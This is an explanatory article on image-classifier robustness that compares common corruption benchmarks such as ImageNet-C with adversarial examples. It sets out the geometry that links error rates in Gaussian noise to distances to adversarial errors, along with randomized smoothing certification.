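# Common image corruptions or adversarial examples: which kind of robustness improves generalisation beyond natural images

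## Three kinds of test for an image classifier, and the dispute over which to improve

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. Modern classifiers are neural networks. Researchers train them on labelled photographs and measure their accuracy on photographs kept out of training. The two collections that dominate robustness research are ImageNet, which in its usual form has 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, which has ten categories and very small pictures. The training images and the ordinary test images come from the same source of unmodified photographs, called the natural image distribution.

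High accuracy on that distribution is a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere. Noise, blur or fog that barely affects a person's ability to recognise an image can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. Visible degradations like these, chosen without reference to any particular classifier, are called common corruptions. Classifiers also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small perturbation chosen to make one particular classifier err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made barely visible changes to a set of correctly labelled photographs, and a well-known network then labelled every one an ostrich. Accuracy also falls on new, unaltered photographs. Since 2019 researchers have argued about whether work on one of these weaknesses helps with the others, and the argument depends on some simple geometry.

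### Images as points

A colour picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 by 32 pixels, so it has 3,072 numbers and corresponds to a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. An ImageNet picture at the common size of 224 by 224 is a point in 150,528 dimensions. Any change to the picture, whether a fog effect or an attacker's perturbation, moves the point.

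A classifier assigns a label to every point in the space, including the vast majority, which look like television static. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. The error set, written $E$, contains every input the classifier labels wrongly. Judging whether an altered picture belongs to $E$ requires knowing its correct label. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) follows the usual convention that an altered picture keeps the label of the original, which is reasonable as long as a person could still recognise the object.

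Two ways of measuring the size of a perturbation $\delta$ recur throughout this literature:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many values change. A perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest perturbation an adversary is allowed, measured in one of these norms. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, sets the budgets for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, and the budget for ImageNet at 4/255 in L-infinity. These budgets assume pixel values that run from 0 to 1.

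The two norms permit different kinds of change. An adversary who shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 stays within the L-infinity budget, but the change has an L2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Changing a single value by 0.5 just fits the L2 budget but is about 16 times the L-infinity budget. A figure for adversarial robustness therefore means little unless the norm and budget are stated.

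### The three tests

Write $p$ for the natural image distribution and $q$ for the distribution that results from taking images from $p$ and corrupting them at random. Ford and colleagues define both corruption robustness and adversarial robustness in terms of the one error set:

$$\text{corruption robustness} = \mathbb{P}_{x \sim q}\,[\,x \notin E\,]$$

$$\text{adversarial robustness} = \mathbb{P}_{x \sim p}\,[\,d(x, E) > \epsilon\,]$$

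Corruption robustness is the chance that the classifier labels a randomly corrupted image correctly, which is its average accuracy on such images. In the second formula, $d(x,E)$ is the distance from a clean image $x$ to the nearest error, so adversarial robustness is the share of clean images with no error within distance $\epsilon$.

The corruption test depends on how often random corruption lands in the error set, while the adversarial test depends on how close the error set comes to the image. A small region of errors near an image is enough to fail it in the adversarial test, even though random noise might almost never land there. In an early example from Szegedy and colleagues, using the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 (the full range of a pixel value) left the digits hardly readable, but a small network still classified 51% of them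 correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, draw the same contrast between average and worst case with slightly different formulas. They define corruption robustness as the average of a classifier's accuracies under different corruption functions $c$, where each accuracy, $\mathbb{P}_{x \sim p}[\,c(x) \notin E\,]$ in the notation above, is weighted by roughly how often that corruption occurs in the world. They define adversarial robustness as the lowest accuracy that a perturbation within the budget can cause, $\min_{\|\delta\| < \epsilon} \mathbb{P}_{x \sim p}[\,x+\delta \notin E\,]$. Taken literally, this formula requires the adversary to use the same perturbation on every image. In practice the adversary may pick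 a new one for each image, as in the definition by distance above, and "adversarial robustness" has that meaning from here on.

The third test measures accuracy on new, unaltered photographs of the same categories. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original construction of both collections as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they went back to the photo-sharing site Flickr, took pictures uploaded in a similar period, and hired online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet set and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 set, depending on the classifier. Random sampling could account for only about one point either way.

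In the notation above, this test measures $\mathbb{P}_{x \sim p'}[x \notin E]$, where $p'$ is the source of the new photographs. Switching the test data to new photographs is called a natural shift, while modifying existing images, for example by adding fog or noise, is called a synthetic shift.

### Searching for nearby errors, and training against them

The corruption test is easy to run: corrupt the images, count the mistakes. The adversarial test is much harder, since it calls for the distance to the nearest error, and Croce and colleagues note that exact computation is NP-hard (intractable in general) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers search for nearby errors instead, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD). The search uses the network's loss $L$, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the right label, and the gradient of that loss with respect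 to the pixel values. For the L-infinity norm, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within the budget and repeat the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $y$ for the right label, $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed perturbations and $\alpha$ for the step size. Each step moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then takes any value that has gone outside the budget and puts it back at the edge.

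An error found by PGD proves that the network can be fooled on that image, but a better search may find errors that PGD misses, so the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on the true adversarial robustness. With the same budget each time, one CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Some defences also stall the search by making the gradients useless, without removing the errors. Croce and colleagues therefore test with AutoAttack, a series of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

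Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner part is a search for the allowed perturbation that hurts the current network most, which PGD solves approximately. The outer part is ordinary training on the perturbed images. The harmful perturbations change as the parameters do, so the search must be repeated for each batch. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, using a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale and seven steps of size 2. It reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images, against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training, and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD. A 2021 entry on the RobustBench leaderboard, which used extra training data, reached 66.56% under attack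 with the same budget.

Gaussian augmentation is much simpler than adversarial training. It adds random noise to the images before each training step, drawing every pixel's change independently from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Ford and colleagues first draw the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$ uniformly between zero and an upper limit (0.4 in several of their experiments), so the network sees nearly clean images as well as very noisy ones. An average over random perturbations replaces the maximum in the min-max formula, so there is no need to search for an adversarial perturbation. This takes far less computation, because seven steps of PGD require seven additional gradient computations for every batch.

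### ImageNet-C and its scores

Before 2019, work on corruptions had no agreed benchmark, so Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C. They applied 15 corruptions from four families (noise, blur, weather and digital) to the ImageNet validation images, which serve as the usual test set. Each corruption has five levels of severity, from barely noticeable to nearly destructive, which makes 75 altered versions of the set. Where possible, the effect also varies between images, so the fog, for example, differs from one picture to the next.

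Most of the corruptions imitate something that happens to real cameras and files. Gaussian noise appears in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and bit errors can cause impulse noise. Frost forms on a lens, and JPEG compression leaves artefacts in the file.

Under the benchmark's rules, researchers should not train on its test corruptions. They may train on other distortions, and the benchmark includes four spare corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning a method. Gaussian augmentation is hard to reconcile with this rule because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions, so Ford and colleagues left that corruption out of their overall scores.

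CIFAR-10-C applies the same method to the CIFAR-10 test images. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, count 19 corruptions in it, including both the 15 and the four extra ones. RobustBench measures corruption robustness as plain accuracy, averaged over corruption types and severities.

For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a score that allowed for some corruptions being harder than others, and so they divided by the errors of a reference network. They chose AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the Corruption Error is

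$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean Corruption Error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. A classifier can earn a low mCE just by being more accurate on everything, clean images included. The relative version removes that advantage by subtracting each network's error on clean images first:

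$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 results for ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, are dated but make a good example. ResNet-50's error on clean images was 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet.

| Family | Corruption | AlexNet mean error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 relative CE |
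|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | 88.6 | 80 | 104 |
| Noise | Shot | 89.4 | 82 | 107 |
| Noise | Impulse | 92.3 | 83 | 107 |
| Blur | Defocus | 82.0 | 75 | 97 |
| Blur | Frosted glass | 82.6 | 89 | 126 |
| Blur | Motion | 78.6 | 78 | 107 |
| Blur | Zoom | 79.8 | 80 | 110 |
| Weather | Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 101 |
| Weather | Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 97 |
| Weather | Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 79 |
| Weather | Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 62 |
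| Digital | Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 89 |
| Digital | Elastic | 64.6 | 85 | 146 |
| Digital | Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 111 |
| Digital | JPEG | 60.7 | 77 | 132 |
| | Mean of the 15 | 78.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |

AlexNet got 88.6% of the images with Gaussian noise wrong, averaged over the severities. ResNet-50's Corruption Error was 80, so its error rate was 80% of AlexNet's, or about 71%. Compared with clean images, ResNet-50's error rose by 47 points (from 23.9% to about 71%) and AlexNet's by 45 (from 43.5% to 88.6%). The ratio of those two rises, as a percentage, is the 104 in the last column.

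ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 over all 15 corruptions, which corresponds to an error rate of about 61%. Its relative mCE was 105.0, which means that it lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet had made classifiers more accurate but had barely changed their robustness to corruption as such. However, the relative score can mislead when AlexNet's own loss is small. AlexNet lost only 17 points to JPEG compression, so ResNet-50's loss of 23 points gives a relative score of 132. That is worse than ResNet-50's score for Gaussian noise, where it lost twice as much accuracy.

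The published ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with added noise also carries compression artefacts. Scores on these files are therefore not comparable with scores on images that have noise applied directly in memory. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained with Gaussian augmentation on the most severe Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 57% when they applied the noise in memory and 10% on the published files, although the two versions look nearly the same to a person.

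The mCE is still in use. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an mCE of 19.6 for a simple classifier trained on top of a very large image network, and *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the formula to models that handle both images and text, with 49 corruptions and a different reference model. Part of the fall in mCE since 2019 may be due to models training on similarly corrupted images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that image collections gathered from the web already contain blurred and compressed pictures.

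### What researchers asked for in 2019

Nicolas Ford, Justin Gilmer, Nicholas Carlini and Ekin Cubuk defined both kinds of robustness in terms of the same error set, and in that paper they asked researchers who propose adversarial defences to report results on benchmarks such as ImageNet-C alongside adversarial robustness. The conference version, Gilmer, Ford and colleagues (2019), kept the title and proposed error on noisy images as a measure for evaluating defences. Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks went further the same year and asked researchers who study adversarial examples to adopt a broader idea of robustness that covers shifts in the test data generally, not only small perturbations.

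## What geometry proves about errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples

The case for testing adversarial defences on noisy images rests partly on a formula. If a classifier's decision boundary is flat near an image, the error rate on noisy copies of that image determines the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so this argument depends heavily on how well the formula holds for curved boundaries.

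### The formula for a flat boundary

Ford and colleagues' half-space model assumes that, for a correctly labelled image $x_0$, the error set is everything on the far side of a flat plane. The assumption is exactly right for a linear classifier with two labels, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds the results and picks a label based on whether the total passes a threshold.

Let $d$ be the distance from $x_0$ to the plane, and let $w$ be the plane's unit normal, pointing from $x_0$ towards the plane. A change $\delta$ takes the image into the error set when it moves the image at least $d$ in that direction, which means $w \cdot \delta \ge d$. The smallest change that an L2 adversary can use to do this is $dw$, which has an L2 size of $d$.

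Now add Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. The noise has as many components as the image has pixel values, but only its projection onto the normal affects the label:

$$w \cdot \eta = \sum_i w_i \eta_i$$

A weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian. This one has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2 = \sigma^2$, because $w$ has length 1. The projection is therefore a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. Writing $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, the error rate $\mu$ on noisy copies of $x_0$ is

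$$\mu = \mathbb{P}[\,w \cdot \eta \ge d\,] = 1 - \Phi(d/\sigma) = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

and solving for the distance gives

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The minus sign is there because $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is negative whenever the error rate is below one half.

Ford and colleagues work an example with $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about $-2.33$, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. Noisy images are much further away, typically at a distance of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, because each of the $n$ pixel values adds $\sigma^2$ on average to the squared length of the noise. This distance is 5.54 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, and about 38.8 for ImageNet at 224 by 224. It varies little between samples, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 in both cases. So if 1% of random changes of size 5.54 cause an error, a well-chosen change 24 times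 smaller will also cause one. On ImageNet the factor is 167. In three dimensions the effect disappears, because the typical noise has a length of only 0.17, which is less than the distance to the plane.

The reason is that random noise is spread over thousands of directions, while an adversary puts the whole perturbation into one. Ford and colleagues also describe this with a sphere of radius $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ around the clean image. Nearly all noisy copies lie close to the sphere's surface, and the plane cuts off a cap containing 1% of that surface. Most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is very near its equator, so a plane that cuts off even 1% has to pass close to the clean image at the centre.

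Lowering the error rate pushes the plane back only slowly:

| Error rate in noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 |

Cutting the error rate in noise 10,000-fold, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance to the nearest error. For very small error rates $\mu$, this distance grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\mu)}$. A linear classifier with no error within CIFAR-10's usual L2 budget of 0.5 can make at most about three mistakes in ten million at $\sigma = 0.1$. At $\sigma = 0.2$, the same distance corresponds to an error rate of 0.6%, because the distance for a given error rate is proportional to $\sigma$.

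The requirements are even stricter on ImageNet. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very heavy noise ($\sigma = 0.6$), the error rate would have to be below $10^{-15}$ for the nearest error to be at an L2 distance of more than 5.0. Perturbations smaller than that barely change how an ImageNet picture looks. Ford and colleagues conclude that substantial L2 robustness on ImageNet will probably require either near-perfect accuracy in heavy noise or a boundary that is far from flat.

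The formula uses L2 distance, but the distance to the same plane can also be measured in other norms. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that the L-infinity distance is $d / \sum_i |w_i|$ when $w$ has length 1. If a CIFAR-10 classifier gives equal weight to all 3,072 values, the sum is about 55, and an L2 distance of 0.23 becomes an L-infinity distance of 0.0042, or roughly 1/255, well inside the usual budget of 8/255. If the classifier used only one pixel value, the L-infinity distance would be 0.23, or 59/255. The error rate in noise would be 1% in both cases, so calculating the L-infinity distance from it requires some knowledge of the weights.

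### What can go wrong when the boundary bends

This argument depends heavily on the boundary being flat. A hypothetical classifier could label every point within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image correctly and every point beyond that wrongly. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ is longer than 5.71 about 1% of the time, so the error rate would be 1%, as in the example above, but the nearest error would be 5.71 away instead of 0.23. Errors can also lie close to the image without raising the error rate in noise much, because random noise almost never lands in a small pocket of errors.

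An error rate in noise therefore implies nothing about the distance from a clean image to its nearest error unless the shape of the decision boundary is restricted. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, assume that its curvature is limited. They compare the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation with the distance to the boundary in a random direction. They also consider intermediate cases, where the adversary can choose the best perturbation within a random $m$-dimensional subspace.

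For a flat boundary, the shortest route to the plane inside the subspace follows the projection of $w$ onto it. If that projection has length $\ell$, the route has length $d/\ell$. A random subspace with $m$ of the $n$ dimensions captures about a fraction $m/n$ of the squared length of any fixed vector, so $\ell$ is about $\sqrt{m/n}$ and

$$\text{distance within the subspace} \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}\; d$$

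The factor is 1 when $m = n$, because the adversary is unrestricted. It rises to $\sqrt{n}$ when $m = 1$ and the adversary is limited to a single random direction, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. An adversary who can use a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum, which may still be invisible. Fawzi and colleagues demonstrated this by hiding imperceptible copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in a photograph, and the network misclassified the picture.

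The approximation is good when $m$ is large. When $m$ is at least about 250, the theorem puts the ratio within about 15% of $\sqrt{n/m}$, with at most a 10% chance of failure for each pair of classes. For a single random direction, with the same chance of failure, it only bounds the ratio between 0.3 and 33 times $\sqrt{n}$, because a random direction may run almost parallel to the plane.

To extend the result to curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues fit balls against the boundary between two classes, on both sides, and find the point where the largest ball that fits is smallest. Its radius, $R$, measures the sharpest bend. (They define the curvature as $1/R$, which is zero for a plane.) Some school geometry shows how large $R$ has to be. A search in a random direction travels about $\sqrt{n}\,d$, and over that distance a surface of radius $R$ departs from its tangent plane by roughly

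$$\frac{(\sqrt{n}\,d)^2}{2R} = \frac{n d^2}{2R}$$

The plane is a good approximation only if this is small compared with $d$, so $R$ must be much larger than $nd/2$. The theorem has a condition of the same form, which is that $R$ must be at least $5\,(n/m)\,d$ times a constant no smaller than 1. When this condition holds, the bounds for the flat case still hold if the lower one is multiplied by 0.875 and the upper one by 1.45.

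This condition is severe because, for a single random direction on ImageNet, the radius would have to be more than 750,000 times the distance to the boundary at every point of the boundary between the two classes. With $m$ at a thousandth of $n$, the requirement drops to 5,000 times. Fawzi and colleagues could not compute $R$ for a real network. They instead plotted two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries were nearly flat except where those of different classes met. They also found that the average ratio was within 10% of $\sqrt{n/m}$ on the four networks they tried.

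Franceschi and colleagues replace the curvature condition with one that is easier to meet. Out to some radius, the boundary near an image must stay between two parallel planes, at distances $(1-\gamma)d$ and $(1+\gamma)d$. The results for linear classifiers then hold up to factors of $1-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. The boundary may have corners, which matters because many networks have boundaries made of flat pieces. Small regions may also break the rule, as long as noise rarely lands in them. They call such a boundary "locally approximately flat", but the radius must be at least as large as the noise under study, which for ordinary Gaussian noise is about $\sqrt{n}$ times the distance to the boundary.

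Franceschi and colleagues also allow noise whose pixels are correlated. If the noise has covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the derivation for the flat boundary goes through with one change. The variance along the normal is $w^\top \Sigma w$ instead of $\sigma^2$, so

$$d = -\Phi^{-1}(\mu)\,\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

Two kinds of noise with the same overall strength can therefore produce very different error rates. Noise that lies entirely along the classifier's normal $w$ does about as much damage as an adversary, while noise at right angles to $w$ does none. Converting an error rate into a distance requires knowing how much of the noise lies along $w$. For independent pixel noise, that share is the same whatever the direction of $w$, which is why the Gaussian formula is so simple.

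This framework also covers some corruptions other than Gaussian noise. Franceschi and colleagues treated coarse rounding of pixel values as uniform random noise and correctly predicted that most ImageNet pictures could be reduced to about 3 bits without changing the label from VGG-19, a standard network. Fog and blur do not add random noise to the pixels, so the theorems cannot be used to convert error rates under these corruptions into distances.

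### A bound for every classifier, but for noisy images

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality needs no assumption about the boundary. It descends from an old problem about enclosing a given area with the least fencing, for which the best shape is a circle. The version for Gaussian noise, which Ford and colleagues take from a 1975 paper by Christer Borell, replaces area with the probability $\mu$ that a noisy image lands in a set $E$. The set is then enlarged by adding every point within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. The inequality states that, among all sets with the same $\mu$, half-spaces gain the least probability when enlarged in this way.

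In symbols, let $x$ be a noisy copy of $x_0$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. For any set $E$ with $\mathbb{P}[x \in E] = \mu$ and any $\epsilon \ge 0$,

$$\mathbb{P}[\,d(x,E) \le \epsilon\,] \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

with equality when $E$ is a half-space. The bound on the median distance takes two more lines. Let $\epsilon^*$ be the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error, so that the left-hand side equals one half at $\epsilon = \epsilon^*$. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to both sides, and using $\Phi^{-1}(\tfrac12) = 0$, gives

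$$0 \ge \Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{\epsilon^*}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \epsilon^* \le -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The right-hand side is the distance from the linear formula. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, at least half of all noisy copies of the image lie within 0.23 of an error. For a distance of 0.5, CIFAR-10's L2 budget, the inequality gives $\Phi(-2.33 + 5)$, so more than 99.6% of the copies lie within that distance of an error. A classifier that mislabels 1% of these noisy images therefore has almost no adversarial robustness at this budget on the rest of them, regardless of its architecture or training.

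Ford and colleagues present this as proof that errors in noise logically imply small adversarial perturbations, which is right for noisy images but not for the clean image at the centre. The clean image is a very untypical point of the distribution, because practically every noisy copy is about 5.54 away from it. The invented classifier that is right everywhere within 5.71 of the clean image satisfies the inequality. Its noisy images are typically only about 0.16 from an error, less than the permitted 0.23, while the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error.

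The bound shows that a high error rate in noise means there are errors close to noisy images, so reducing that rate is necessary for robustness on those images. It may not be enough, because errors could have a tiny total probability and still be scattered so widely that one lies near almost every point.

### Natural images are not concentrated in the way noise is

If natural images behaved like Gaussian noise, the same argument would show that any classifier with a modest error rate on clean photographs has errors close to nearly all of them. Mathematicians call it concentration of measure when every set of moderate probability lies close to almost everything else. Several papers from 2018 and 2019 proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable for concentrated distributions, such as inputs spread evenly over high-dimensional spheres. Whether photographs are concentrated is an empirical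 question, which Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to answer in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*.

Let $E_\epsilon$ be the set $E$ together with everything within $\epsilon$ of it. With $p$ again standing for the natural image distribution, the quantity they estimate is

$$h(\alpha, \epsilon) = \inf\,\{\, p(E_\epsilon) \;:\; p(E) \ge \alpha \,\}$$

This is the smallest share of images that can lie within $\epsilon$ of an error when the classifier gets at least a share $\alpha$ wrong, so no classifier with that error rate can do better under attack. Finding the exact minimum would mean searching through all possible error sets, so they searched through simple ones. For L-infinity distance, they grouped the most densely packed images into clusters, drew a box around each cluster and took everything outside the boxes as the error set, which keeps errors away from the densest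 regions. For L2 distance, they used unions of balls. They chose the sets on training images and measured them on test images. They also proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the sets become more complex and the number of images grows.

| Data and budget | Error set (% of test images) | Within the budget of an error (%) | Error of a trained robust classifier under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
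| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 1.35 | 8.28 | 10.70 |
| MNIST, L2 1.5 | 1.08 | 2.12 | 20.00 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 14.22 | 29.21 | 52.96 |

The classifiers in the last column had error rates on clean images similar to those of the sets they are compared with. On MNIST under L-infinity attack, the trained classifier was already close to the estimated limit. On CIFAR-10 it was far from the limit, so Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration cannot be the only reason classifiers are vulnerable. The true limit may be lower still, since a wider search could find a better error set. But even if such a set exists, there may be no training method that can produce a classifier with those errors.

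Later progress on CIFAR-10 supports their reading. The 2021 RobustBench entry cut the error under attack to 33.44% at the same budget, which shows that much of the gap was reducible.

The contrast between clean and noisy images is greatest in L2 distance. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set that contains 5.14% of CIFAR-10 test images and grows to only 5.83% when enlarged by 0.49. For noisy copies of a single image, with $\sigma = 0.1$, the isoperimetric inequality implies that any set containing 5.14% of them must grow to at least 99.9% when enlarged by the same distance. No comparable bound forces errors to be near clean photographs, so if they are near, the cause must lie at least partly in how networks are built and trained.

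### Turning accuracy in noise into a guarantee

The same expression appears a third time in a method for building robust classifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$ and construct a new one, $g$, by majority vote over noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}[\,f(x + \eta) = c\,], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

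Suppose that $f$ gives label $A$ to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x_0$, with $p_A$ above one half, and an adversary then shifts the image by $\delta$. Nothing else is known about $f$, so to determine whether the shift can change the majority vote, the proof considers the worst case, which is the classifier with this value of $p_A$ that gives label $A$ least often to noisy copies of the shifted image. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the best test for telling two distributions apart, shows that this classifier is linear, with a boundary at right angles to $\delta$.

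From there the linear formula finishes the proof. The boundary of this worst-case classifier lies at a distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x_0$, and the shift moves the image straight towards it by $\|\delta\|_2$. The share of votes for $A$ is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $A$ is the correct label and $\mu = 1 - p_A$ is the error rate of $f$ in noise, this radius equals $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a 1% error rate, no perturbation smaller than 0.23 can change the vote. The radius cannot be improved without knowing more about $f$, because the worst-case classifier does change its label just beyond it. When there are more than two labels and $p_B$ is the share of the runner-up, the guaranteed radius is $\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)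 - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$.

In practice nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$, so large radii need heavy noise, which lowers accuracy. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks with Gaussian augmentation, since a network trained only on clean images need not label noisy ones correctly. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, the smoothed classifier had an ordinary accuracy of 67%, and it classified 49% of test images correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, ordinary accuracy was 44%, and 12% of images were classified correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least 3.0.

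An L2 radius of 1.0 allows a single pixel value to change from black to white, or 1,000 values to change by 8 each on the 0–255 scale. This is small compared with the L-infinity budget for ImageNet, because changing every value by 4/255 has an L2 size of 6.1. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later versions of the method that use other kinds of noise to certify regions of different shapes. It also describes negative results about the method.

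Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures tolerate more noise, so smoothing can guarantee a larger radius for them even though the formula for the radius does not include the dimension. For example, averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 224 by 224 picture gives a 56 by 56 picture with only a quarter of the noise, so the object remains recognisable at a much higher $\sigma$.

The expression $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ thus has three readings, each for a different distance:

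| Distance | Classifier | Relation to $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ |
|---|---|---|
| From a clean image to the nearest error | Linear | Equal to it |
| From a noisy image to the nearest error (median) | Any | At most this |
| From a clean image to the nearest point where the majority vote changes | Smoothed version of any classifier | At least this |

Half-spaces are the extreme case in both general results. They keep errors as far as possible from noisy images, and they let an adversary overturn the vote with the smallest possible shift. The 2019 dispute, however, was mostly about ordinary networks and clean images, where none of the three readings holds without an assumption about the shape of the boundary.

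### Classifiers that look stable under random noise

The linear formula also has an uncomfortable implication for anyone who uses noise as a test. If the boundary can be so much closer than the noise is long, a classifier may pass a test with quite large random changes and still be open to tiny chosen ones. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a version of this. Let a flat boundary lie at a distance $d$ from an image, and draw random changes evenly from a ball of radius $r \ge d$. The chance that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

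$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d^2}{r^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

For fixed $d$ and $r$, this shrinks exponentially as the dimension $n$ grows. With $r = 5d$ on CIFAR-10, it is about $3 \times 10^{-28}$, so random testing would almost certainly miss the error.

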